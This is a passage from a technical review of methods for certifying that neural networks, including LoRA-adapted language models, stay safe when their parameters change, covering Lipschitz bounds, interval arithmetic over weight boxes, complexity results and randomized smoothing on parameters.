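The product bound for W₁ is almost three times the true slope, because W₂ stretches the first feature most while v gives more weight to the second. Each extra layer can introduce another such mismatch.

These figures hold only at the centre, because the weights and features can be larger elsewhere in the ball. In a ball of radius R, each layer's norm can grow by at most R. Putting the larger norms into the products, and bounding the features by products too, gives a limit L_R that holds for the whole ball. Solving R = 2/L_R gives a certified radius of 0.193. A numerical search finds a failing model 0.44 from the centre, so the true radius lies between 0.193 and 0.44.

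Tsai and colleagues also allow for this growth by using the largest features possible anywhere in the box when several layers change. They measure a change by its largest entry, so the right stretch factor for a later layer is its largest row sum of absolute weights. Their single-layer theorem uses row sums, but the formula they reuse for several layers uses column sums, which can give an unsound limit. For example, a layer with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) turns a change of 1 in both inputs into a change of 2, although its largest column sum is 1.

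### A controller that feeds back into itself

A recurrent controller applies the same weights over and over, so a small difference can feed on itself. Let D(t) be the distance at time t between the internal states of two controllers whose parameters differ by δ. Suppose the dynamics can magnify an existing difference at a rate of at most K, and the parameter change adds at most cδ per second. Grönwall's inequality then gives

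$$D'(t)\le K\,D(t)+c\,\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad D(T)\le c\,\delta\,T\,e^{KT}.$$

This limit is very loose because its exponential comes from assuming that the difference always grows at the fastest possible rate. Over 4 simulated seconds, the factor Te^{KT} is 218 for K = 1 and about 11,900 for K = 2.

Scrivens calculates the limit L as ‖W_out‖ · exp(‖W_rec‖T) · T, where W_out and W_rec are the output and recurrent weights, and gets L = 3,227 for a controller with 240 parameters. This formula is incomplete because it gives a limit of zero when all the output weights are zero, even though changing one of them would change the controller's output. It also leaves out feedback through the world, where a changed output moves the robot differently and so changes what the controller observes next.

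He gets a much smaller figure, 112, by following the path the centre controller actually takes. For each parameter, an equation tracks how much a tiny change in it would have shifted the state up to that point. This method calculates the slope at the centre instead of sampling it, but it doesn't give a limit for the whole ball. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) restates the theorem that a function's Lipschitz constant is the largest length its gradient reaches anywhere on the domain.

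If 112 is the exact slope at the centre, then Scrivens's sampled estimate, which is 13 times smaller, is too low, and 112 is not "13× conservative" as he says. The random-probe formula explains a factor of about 4.6 at this size, and the rest may come from how he combined the sensitivities into one number. His certificates for up to 17,408 parameters depend on the slope not rising inside the ball, because they use slopes at the centre, although he describes them as unconditional.

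A limit on curvature would remove that condition. Write G for ‖g‖, and suppose the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance. At distance r, the score has then fallen by at most Gr + Hr²/2, and setting this equal to the margin gives

$$r=\frac{2m}{G+\sqrt{G^2+2Hm}}.$$

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves an inequality of this kind for the training loss of a broad class of networks, building up the curvature constant module by module. In the earlier example with the output θ₁θ₂, G is √2, H is 1 and m is 2, so the formula gives 1.035, the exact distance to the nearest failure. If H is small, r is close to m/G, so the slope at the centre is nearly enough to calculate it. Scrivens's recurrent controllers use a smooth activation function, so he could in principle bound H, but he doesn't report doing so. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope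 jumps, so they generally have no finite H.

He also tested four feedforward ReLU controllers with 130 to 4,610 parameters and lists the same trajectory constant, 45.7, for all of them, although sensitivities calculated from each network's own weights should differ. For two of the four, his sampled constants are higher than this, at 60.0 and 63.7. If those figures include the safety factor of 2.5, the measured slopes were about 24 and 25, which is consistent with a bound of 45.7. Otherwise, the measured slopes exceed 45.7, and the bound is wrong for those two networks.

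### A bound for adapters on language models

Scrivens's companion paper derives a bound for LoRA adapters on a transformer. Each of the transformer's K layers has an attention step and a feedforward step, and each step adds its result to its input. Layer normalisation rescales the features before each step. The adapter turns an attention weight matrix W into W + BA, where A and B are small matrices. The derivation has three steps:

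1. Changing A and B changes the weight matrix by about BΔA + ΔB·A. The norm of this is at most √2 · max(‖A‖, ‖B‖) · ‖Δθ‖, where Δθ is the whole change to the adapter's numbers.
2. The new weights change how much each token draws on the others. The limit on the resulting change in the attention output multiplies the result of step 1 by the norms of the key and value matrices and the square of the normalised features' length, and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the number of features per attention head.
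3. The change then passes through all the later layers, so its effect on the final output can grow by the product of those layers' Lipschitz constants.

His final constant for layer k is

$$L_k=\frac{\|\gamma_k\|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\cdot\frac{\max\|W_v\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cdot\sqrt{2n},$$

where γ_k holds the scale weights of the layer normalisation, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, W_v is a value matrix and n is the number of adapted matrices per layer.

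This formula doesn't follow from the steps. It drops the key matrix, the features' length and the norms of A and B. Step 2 also lacks a factor for changes to the query matrix. The attention scores scale with the square of the features' length, and the values they weight scale with the length, so the limit needs the length cubed. The factor ‖γ_k‖/√ε limits how much layer normalisation can amplify a change in its input. The adapter in layer k comes after that layer's normalisation, so this factor belongs with the later layers.

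The most serious omission is the product in step 3. The radii Scrivens lists for four model sizes all equal 0.3/(K·L_k), where 0.3 is the margin. This formula has no factor for later layers, which amounts to assuming that they never magnify a difference. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) keeps this factor. At each block, it multiplies the difference so far by the block's input constant, then adds the effect of the block's own parameter change, so the effect of an early change is multiplied by the input constant of every later block. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) derives a transformer block's constants for changes in its parameters and in its input.

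The factor matters a great deal in deep models. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that a layer that adds its result to its input can double a difference even if the added part doesn't stretch anything. The last column below shows what doubling at every later layer would do to Scrivens's radii:

| Model size | Layers K | L_k | Scrivens's radius | Radius with doubling |
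|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 259.7 | 0.00058 | 0.00039 |
| Small | 6 | 165.2 | 0.00030 | 0.000029 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 142.5 | 0.00018 | 0.0000005 |
| Qwen-7B | 28 | 94.0 | 0.00011 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Doubling is a mild assumption for a worst-case proof. With ε = 0.00001, the value that matches the constants in the table, a single layer normalisation can stretch a difference by a factor of 316. This happens only when a token's features are almost identical, so that their variance is close to zero. If a proof could show that the variance stays above 1 throughout the ball, the factor would fall to about 1. Even then, growth of 10% per later layer would make the Qwen-size radius about five times smaller.

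A single gradient step can be dozens of times longer than the radius listed for the Qwen-size ball. Scrivens concludes that two steps fit inside the ball because he takes the length of a step to be the learning rate, 0.00005. But AdamW, the optimiser in his Qwen experiment, moves each parameter by roughly that much early in training. One layer's adapter has 45,056 parameters, so a single step can be about 0.01 long.

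*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a finite bound on this sensitivity for transformers whose parameters stay in a bounded region. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the text, but its constant is a product over the model's components, so it can still be enormous.

### The GPT-2 test

For the GPT-2 test, Scrivens estimated the sensitivity of perplexity instead of deriving a bound. He probed the 147,456 adapter parameters in 100 random directions at seven scales and multiplied the result by 5. This gave an L of 0.168, which was used for the earlier figures of about 97 for m/L and a radius capped at 2.53.

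In this many dimensions, the steepest of 100 random probes has only about 1/127 of the full slope. Even with the safety factor of 5, L is roughly 25 times too low. Correcting for that would raise L to about 4.2 and lower m/L from 97 to 3.8. That is still above 2.53, so the certificate might still hold, but only because of the cap, and only if the slope rises little inside the ball.

Scrivens also tested 100 random models outside the ball. Eight were unsafe, all at distances greater than 1.5 times the capped radius (about 3.8). If L = 0.168 held everywhere, no model closer than 97 would fail. That L therefore cannot hold over the whole distance unless all eight were more than 38 times the capped radius away. A failure at distance 4, for instance, would require an average slope of about 4.1.

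These failures don't disprove the capped certificate, which requires L to hold only up to 2.53. But Scrivens found them in random directions, where slopes are usually far below the maximum. Perplexity also grows exponentially with the loss, so it can climb very quickly once the loss starts to rise. The most harmful direction could reach the limit much sooner, perhaps inside the ball. A gradient-guided search like Tsai and colleagues' attack would be a much stronger test than the 50 random models that passed.

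### Equal models at unequal distances

A certified radius also depends on how the parameters represent the model. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight w. Multiplying u by 100 and dividing w by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input. Now suppose the input is 1 and the output uw must stay above 0.5. The nearest failure is 0.41 away from (u, w) = (1, 1) but only 0.005 away from (100, 0.01), because changes in w are now multiplied by 100. A certified ball around (1, 1) would also exclude (100, 0.01), even though both points give the same function.

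LoRA adapters can be rescaled in the same way. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged but moves the adapter to a different point in parameter space. Certificates are still sound, but their radii are hard to compare, and a developer may be able to enlarge the ball by rebalancing the weights before building it.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, show that rescaling can make bounds based on ordinary norms arbitrarily pessimistic. Their alternative lists every path through the network and multiplies the weights along each one. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change these products. If Φ(θ) is the full list, they prove that

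$$\|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')\|_1\le \max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1$$

whenever no weight has opposite signs in the two models. In the one-neuron example, Φ is just uw. The bound therefore certifies all pairs of positive weights with a product between 0.5 and 1.5, including (100, 0.01).

A large network has too many paths to list, but two forward passes give the exact distance if no weight in one model is larger in absolute value than its counterpart in the other. Pruning and rounding towards zero both satisfy this condition. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 12 million parameters, the calculation took about 15 milliseconds.

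Every model in a largest-entry ball satisfies the sign condition only if the radius is no larger than the smallest absolute weight, which is usually close to zero in a large network. The theorem also excludes attention, so it doesn't cover standard language models.

Large and colleagues change the norm differently. Their modular norm multiplies the size of each layer's change by a factor that depends on how sensitive the later layers are, then takes the largest result. If every module meets their conditions, the output changes by at most one unit per unit of this norm, so L is 1 by construction. A layer that comes before very sensitive layers can still change only a little, but each layer gets its own limit, so one sensitive layer no longer restricts all the others. A linear layer meets the conditions only while its spectral norm stays small enough, and Large and colleagues do not enforce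 this during training.

### Training for low sensitivity

Newhouse and colleagues enforced such limits throughout training. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text, capped the norm of every weight matrix, and replaced components that have no global Lipschitz constant, such as standard attention. The resulting Lipschitz constants limit how much the output can change when the input changes. They are also relevant to parameter changes, because the effect of changing an early layer's weights depends on how strongly the later layers respond to their inputs.

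With a proved constant of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Loosening the caps raised accuracy to 36.5% and the constant to 10¹¹⁰. To match the baseline, the model needed a constant of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. If a parameter bound had a constant that large, a margin of 1 would give a radius of 10⁻²⁶⁴, too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

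The model's true sensitivity is probably far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. Finding the exact constant is computationally hard, so they multiplied and added limits for the separate components, and those limits compound with depth. A smaller transformer, with 2 million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a constant below 2.

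Image classifiers have scaled much further. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, in *LipNeXt*, keep the constant at 1 in models with one to two billion parameters, using weight matrices that preserve the length of a vector. They certify predictions against changes to the image, not to the weights, but the same design would also help a parameter certificate. Consider a plain 28-layer ReLU network in which every matrix has norm 1, the input has length 1 and the margin is 0.5. Within distance R of the centre, each norm is at most 1 + R, so

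$$L_R\le\sqrt{28}\,(1+R)^{27},$$

which gives a certified radius of about 0.036. If each matrix could instead stretch some direction by a factor of 2 and the margin stayed the same, the radius would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The changed matrices need not preserve length themselves, because the factor (1 + R)²⁷ already allows for the extra stretching.

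## Certifying boxes of parameters with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps more detail than a Lipschitz bound, which summarizes a network's sensitivity as one number. Interval arithmetic starts with a parameter box, which gives each parameter a range, and calculates lower and upper limits for every number the network computes on a given input. If the lower limit on the output score is positive, every model in the box is safe on that input. The ranges can be wide for harmless parameters and narrow for critical ones.

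### Pushing a box through a network

Earlier methods propagated boxes of inputs through a network with fixed weights. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended them to boxes of weights. Each layer then multiplies weights by features when both are known only to lie within intervals. The product of two such numbers takes its extreme values when both are at a limit, so one calculates the four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. To add intervals, one adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease, so one applies them to both limits.

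For example, take a network with the input x = (2, 1) and two hidden ReLU units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{11}x_1+w_{12}x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{21}x_1+w_{22}x_2),\quad s=v_1h_1+v_2h_2.$$

At the centre, the first unit's weights are (1, 1), the second's are (1, −1), and the output weights are (1, −1). Every weight may then move by up to 0.1:

| Quantity | Value at the centre | Limits over the box |
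|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| v₁h₁ | 3 | 2.43 to 3.63 |
| v₂h₂ | −1 | −1.43 to −0.63 |
| s | 2 | 1.00 to 3.00 |

The score stays above zero, so the whole box is safe. If every weight may move by up to ε, the lower limit on the score is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(3-3\varepsilon)-(1+\varepsilon)(1+3\varepsilon)=2-10\varepsilon,$$

which reaches zero at ε = 0.2. This is also the exact radius in the largest-entry norm. Moving every weight by 0.2 in its most harmful direction gives hidden values of 2.4 and 1.6 and a score of 0.8 × 2.4 − 1.2 × 1.6 = 0. Interval arithmetic is exact here because each weight appears only once in the formula for the score.

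### Why the limits become loose

When a number appears more than once in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as independent. Suppose the same two hidden units feed two outputs, with weights (1, 1) for the correct class and (0, 2) for a wrong one. At the centre the outputs are 4 and 2. If every weight can move by 0.1, the correct output can fall to 3.06 and the wrong one can rise to 3.06, so the certified gap is zero. But the bound on the correct output uses h₂ = 0.7 and the bound on the wrong one uses h₂ = 1.3, and no model has both. Subtracting the wrong class's output weights from the correct class's before multiplying makes h₂ appear only once and gives the true minimum gap, 0.60. Wicker and colleagues recommend merging the last layer with the specification in this way.

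That repair works only for the last layer. In a deeper network, each early unit affects the output along many paths, and these effects partly cancel because the weights have different signs. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it adds absolute values. A rough estimate assumes n units per layer, half of them active, and independent, normally distributed weights. Each hidden layer after the first then multiplies the overestimate of a first-layer weight's effect by about √(n/π). With 400 units per layer, the overestimate is 11-fold for two hidden layers, 127-fold for three and about 1,400-fold for four. Trained weights are not independent, so these figures only indicate the scale. Wide intervals increase the overestimate further, because a unit that might be active in some model has to count as active.

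Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds for convolutional layers, because they use the same weight at many positions in an image and interval arithmetic lets that weight take a different value at each position. Bounds on averages over several inputs are loose for the same reason. Suppose the score is 1 + wx and must be positive for the model to be correct, the two test inputs are x = 1 and x = −1, and w can lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. Each input fails for some w, so the certified accuracy is zero, but no single w makes both fail, so the true minimum is 50%.

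Wicker and colleagues also tried a tighter method, which bounds each layer by linear functions instead of constants. On a collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 512 units, it raised one certified probability from 97.4% to 98.0%, but took 723 seconds instead of 136.

### From Bayesian networks to nested boxes

Wicker and colleagues bounded the probability that a network drawn from a Bayesian posterior is safe. They drew weight vectors at random, built a box around each, and kept the boxes that interval arithmetic certified. The total probability of the certified boxes, counting any overlap only once, is a lower limit on the probability of safety. *Probabilistic Safety* reports that, for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, this limit exceeded 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023)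 adds boxes of provably unsafe weights, which give an upper limit.

These boxes have to be wide relative to the posterior's spread. The classifier has about 269,000 parameters, and if they vary independently, a box must extend about 5.1 standard deviations either side of the mean for every parameter to contain 90% of the probability. A box extending one standard deviation contains almost none of it, so adding thousands of such boxes would not help.

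*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes to limit how much a network forgets old tasks. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight a centre and a radius. It trains the centres on a task, then shrinks the radii until the worst-case accuracy is a chosen fraction of the centre's accuracy. The box for the next task must lie inside the current one. In one run, the centre's accuracy on the first task was 95.3% and the chosen fraction was 95%, so later training could not push accuracy on that task below about 90.5%.

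An inequality in the printed theorem is reversed. It gives the smaller, later box a worst-case loss at least as large as the earlier box's, but shrinking a box can only lower its worst-case loss or leave it unchanged, which is what the guarantee needs. A more important practical problem is that the program uses running averages over the last few batches to decide when to stop shrinking the box, so the guarantee is only an estimate until someone checks the finished box on all the data.

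Wołczyk and colleagues split the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each and compared InterContiNet with methods that give no guarantee. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, InterContiNet averaged 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for the best alternative. It did worse on the harder versions, scoring 77.8% against 84.4% at classifying digits as odd or even, and 40.7% against 49.4% at identifying which of the ten digits was shown. The certified limits could also be very loose. With the chosen fraction set at 5% on a clothing dataset, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%, but the guaranteed accuracy was below 5%.

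### Searching for a large box

InterContiNet finds a valid box by shrinking, with no attempt to find the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues made the size of the region the objective. They define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current model and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T,$$

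where φ is a loss, the average runs over the task's data distribution, and δ is the highest acceptable average. The largest such region is too hard to compute, so they restrict T to boxes, replace the distribution with N examples, and use interval arithmetic to limit the loss. If φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ) is the resulting upper limit on example i, the problem becomes

$$\max_T |T|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bar\phi(T,x_i,y_i)\le\delta,$$

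where |T| measures the size of the box. A primal-dual search solves it approximately by attaching a price λ to violations:

$$\mathcal{L}(T,\lambda)=|T|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bar\phi(T,x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

The search alternates between changing the bounds of the box to increase 𝓛 and updating λ, which it raises if the average loss exceeds δ and lowers otherwise, but never below zero. (The printed update rules have both signs reversed for this definition of 𝓛.) Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The search may end on a box that breaks the limit, so a final pass calculates the minimum accuracy over the box. This pass is the certificate, and it is valid even if the search went badly.

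Each interval calculation takes at most about four times as long as an ordinary forward pass, because it uses a formula that works with the centres and half-widths of whole matrices. This formula gives slightly looser bounds than the four-product rule. In the first example, it gives a lowest score of 0.94 instead of 1.00.

Once the box exists, any training method can produce an update. Projection then moves each parameter that has left the box back to its nearest limit, which takes almost no time. For example, if the box allows a weight to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and an update sets it to 1.25, projection changes it to 1.1.

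Each task gives a box, and the model must stay in all of them. If the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second allows 1.0 to 1.3, the intersection is 1.0 to 1.1. The published procedure stops when the intersection is empty. This should not happen while every task meets its requirement, because the search builds the new box around the current model, which already lies in the old box. The main risk is that the intersection becomes too narrow for further learning. A developer who keeps some examples from earlier tasks can reduce this risk by discarding the old boxes and computing a new one around the current model.

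### A large box in the wrong directions

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search kept enlarging the box for more than 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. Later steps mainly widened the ranges of weights that had little effect on the output and narrowed the ranges of those that mattered. The researchers therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. After an update, the program projects the model onto either the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

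They also tried biasing the search by fixing some weights and growing the box only in the others. The best choice of weights depends on what the model will learn next. In a test on two MNIST tasks, an unbiased box allowed 20% accuracy on the second task. Fixing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to about 39%. Choosing the free weights using a few examples from the second task raised it to 73%, with 82.5% of the weights fixed. The standard deviations were large, at 15 to 25 points over 15 runs. Using examples from the second task does not weaken the guarantee about the first, but a developer may not have them in advance.

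A model trained on only two digits also tends to assign every new image confidently to one of them, and its parameters may then have to change a lot before it can predict anything else. To reduce this tendency, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fed the model random noise during training and penalised confident answers.

### What the experiments certified

The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified end to end was a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. They averaged results over 100 random splits of the digits. When the network had to identify any digit seen so far, its accuracy was competitive with methods that give no guarantee. It kept more of its first-task accuracy than those methods did when it classified digits as odd or even. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box, compared with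 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

In the other experiments, the certificate covered only a classifier at the end of a larger network:

| Experiment | Network | Parameters that the box covers |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | Small convolutional network | All |
| Split-CIFAR10 | ResNet18 image network | Final classifier only |
| Hate speech | Five language embedding models | One linear layer |
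| Sentiment | Language embedding models | One linear layer |

For Split-CIFAR10, they trained all of ResNet18 on the first pair of classes, then updated only the classifier on the remaining four pairs. Average accuracy was again similar to that of the alternatives. On the animal-or-vehicle version, average accuracy was consistently higher, but the certified minimum was lower than the accuracy the alternatives reached.

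The hate-speech experiment used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear layer on these numbers to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, built a box around the layer's parameters, and updated the layer on five other datasets. The sentiment experiment started with a classifier for English reviews and updated it on other languages. In both cases they certified useful minimum accuracies on the original task, usually with little loss of accuracy on the new one. They describe this as the first evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting can work in real language-model applications.

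However, the language models stayed frozen, so the experiments did not test updates to a language model's own weights, even through a LoRA adapter. They also avoid the main weakness of interval arithmetic. A linear layer has no hidden units, and each of its weights appears only once in the comparison between classes, so the calculation is exact for each text. The bound becomes loose only when averaged over texts, because different models in the box may get different texts wrong.

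In deeper networks, the overestimate is greatest for weights in the early layers, so the search gives them very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers can become effectively frozen. Certifying only the last layer is the extreme case, in which all earlier layers are fixed.

### From a test set to new inputs

A minimum accuracy over N examples does not by itself guarantee the same accuracy on new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

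$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at most β. For 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.027. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error rate on the sample must therefore be at most 7.3%. With only 200 examples per task, the number their method draws when it recomputes a box from stored data, the correction grows to 8.7 points.

A single Hoeffding correction covers every model in a fixed box T. Each example has a worst-case loss φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ) that is at least as large as the loss of any model in T. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true average of these worst-case losses from above, so it also bounds the true average loss of all models in T at once.

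But the inequality requires the box to be fixed before the sample is drawn. If the box was optimised on the same examples, it may be wide in directions that are harmless only for those examples. Suppose a text classifier has 500 rare features, each present in one text in 2,000. In a sample of 2,000 texts, about 184 of these features will never appear. Their weights have no effect on the sample, so a search for the largest box can widen it without limit along those weights. Yet about 9% of new texts contain at least one of the missing features, and a model in the box could misclassify all those texts. The error measured on the sample would not increase, and the correction of 2.7 points would be far too small.

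The paper's text calls for a held-out evaluation set, but its algorithm computes the box on the data used to train the model. Wołczyk and colleagues list the same problem among InterContiNet's limitations. Using a fresh sample for the final pass solves this problem. A developer who also uses that sample to choose among k saved boxes should divide β by k. The Split-MNIST settings save ten boxes, so dividing β by ten would raise the correction for 2,000 examples from 2.7 to 3.6 points.

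No correction is needed when every input can be listed. Anisimov and colleagues adapted the method to simulated agents that move on a grid, where they could list every state with an unsafe action. Their method requires knowing which actions are unsafe in each state, but not how the environment responds to every action. After training on a new task, agents that stayed inside the box remained safe on the old one, while agents trained with a method that only penalised changes to important weights no longer met the safety constraints.

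### Finding the smallest harmful change exactly

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) searches for the exact distance to the nearest failure. It changes only one layer, so everything before that layer is constant for a given input. The unknown weight changes can then be treated as an unknown input, and existing verification programs can search over them. If several layers change, the unknowns multiply each other and this approach fails. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the search to small changes in several layers.

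The test network had 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and ten outputs, and was trained to give unusual labels to 100 secret images as a watermark to prove ownership. The minimum change to the 1,500 output weights needed to alter an image's label ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 across the images, measured by the largest change to any single weight. If the hidden layer stays fixed, no change below the smallest of these distances can alter any of the 100 labels, so that distance is an exact safe radius for the watermark.

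They found these distances by linear programming, but for a single image there is a formula. Let h be the hidden values, all at least zero, and let g be the gap between the highest output and the runner-up. The most harmful change of size r lowers every weight of the winner and raises every weight of the runner-up, which reduces the gap by 2r times the sum of h. The radius is therefore

$$r=\frac{g}{2\sum_i h_i}.$$

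In Goldberger and colleagues' small worked example, the hidden values are 0 and 2 and the gap is 4, so the formula gives r = 1. Their linear program and interval arithmetic both give the same answer. The formula also explains why the new label in their experiment was always the original runner-up. The sum is the same for every competing label, so the label with the smallest gap needs the smallest parameter change to win.

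The exact method became impractical when the specification covered a whole region of inputs. Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network by alternately changing its last layer and verifying the result. They stopped after several days, while verifying the network after its third change.

### Why exact answers are hard in general

Exact verification is already intractable in the worst case when only the inputs vary. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that the problem moves into a different complexity class when the parameters vary. His theorem has two parts:

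1. Deciding whether some model in a parameter box reaches a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.
2. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every model in a parameter box is safe is ∀ℝ-complete, which is the matching class for proving that no solution exists.

The first part holds even for networks with no activation functions, for which the usual verification questions about inputs take only polynomial time. The difficulty comes from multiplying weights together. Wurm's proof turns each unknown in a system of equations into a weight. The network multiplies two weights in successive layers, and the output specification checks whether their product is 1. The input is a single fixed vector, so the problem can be hard even when the operating domain contains only one prompt.

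Shrinking the box doesn't make the problem easy either, because the theorem still holds when the widths shrink as any chosen power of one over the number of parameters. No polynomial-time method can always find the largest safe scaling of a box unless P = NP, because such a method would also answer Wurm's second question. Wurm also shows that mixed-integer programs, which many exact verifiers use, cannot encode the problem at polynomial size unless ∃ℝ = NP.

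The theorem doesn't directly cover a ball in which all parameters can move equally, because its boxes hold many of them fixed. Its proof uses some parameters in two places, as convolutional layers do, and Wurm does not know whether the problem stays as hard when each parameter appears only once. The theorem also doesn't rule out quick certificates for a smaller radius.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a little random noise cannot be relied on to make hard cases easy by disturbing finely tuned weights, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on every network after independent Gaussian noise with σ = 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 was added to each parameter, then NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve efficiently. Most computer scientists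 consider this very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof turns a logic formula with m clauses into a network. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the network's output exceeds a threshold for some input. If every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, the output stays below the threshold for every input. In both cases the highest output is at least m/60 from the threshold, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian then shows that moving every parameter by at most r changes the output by at most 23mr, so noise of the stated size almost never moves the highest output across the threshold.

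By the same inequality, in the safe case every model within (m/60) ÷ (23m) = 1/1,380 ≈ 0.0007 of the centre, in the largest-entry norm, is also safe. In the unsafe case the centre fails, so there is no safe ball. Therefore, unless P = NP, no sound polynomial-time method can return a positive radius for every network whose true radius is at least 0.0007.

This difficulty comes from checking the centre over a continuous range of inputs, and it disappears if the operating domain is a short list of inputs. Both theorems also concern worst-case networks, and trained networks may be much easier to check.

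## Certificates from random noise on the parameters

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without tracing anything through the network. It scores many copies of the model, each with random noise added to its parameters, and certifies a summary of the scores, such as the median. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the median version to protect object detectors against altered images. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) moved the noise from the image to the parameters.

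### How far the median can fall

Let f(θ) be the score of a single model, for example the share of listed prompts that it refuses. The noise G changes every parameter by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The smoothed score at θ is the median of f(θ + G). A low percentile of the scores around the original model θ₀ is then a floor for the smoothed score of every nearby model:

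$$\operatorname{median} f(\theta_0+\delta+G)\ \ge\ \text{the }\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)\text{ quantile of } f(\theta_0+G)\quad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon.$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around θ₀ with the cloud around θ₀ + δ:

1. Choose a score c and call a copy bad if it scores below c. Let p be the share of bad copies around θ₀.
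2. Moving the centre by δ changes the likelihood of the copy θ₀ + z by a factor of exp((z·δ − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²). For a given δ, this factor depends only on how far z reaches in the direction of δ.
3. The bad share therefore grows most if the bad copies are exactly those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).
4. That boundary lies at −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old centre, and the new centre is less than ε closer to it. The new bad share is therefore less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).
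5. If p is at most Φ(−ε/σ), the new bad share is below one half, so the new median is at least c. The highest c that meets this condition is the quantile in the formula.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−ε/σ) = Φ(−1) = 0.159. The 15.9th percentile of scores among noisy copies of the original model is therefore a lower bound on the median score among noisy copies of any model within distance 1. The percentile depends only on the ratio ε/σ, so a radius of 2σ uses the 2.3rd percentile and a radius of 3σ uses the 0.13th.

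The network's architecture doesn't appear in the proof, and f may jump. The same is true of smoothing with the mean, which Chen and colleagues use. If f lies between 0 and 1, its mean over the noise changes by at most 1/(√(2π)σ) ≈ 0.4/σ per unit of distance. Noise therefore supplies a proved Lipschitz constant even for a refusal rate, which has none of its own. A sharper bound for the mean is

$$\operatorname{mean} f(\theta_0+\delta+G)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

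where μ is the mean at the original centre.

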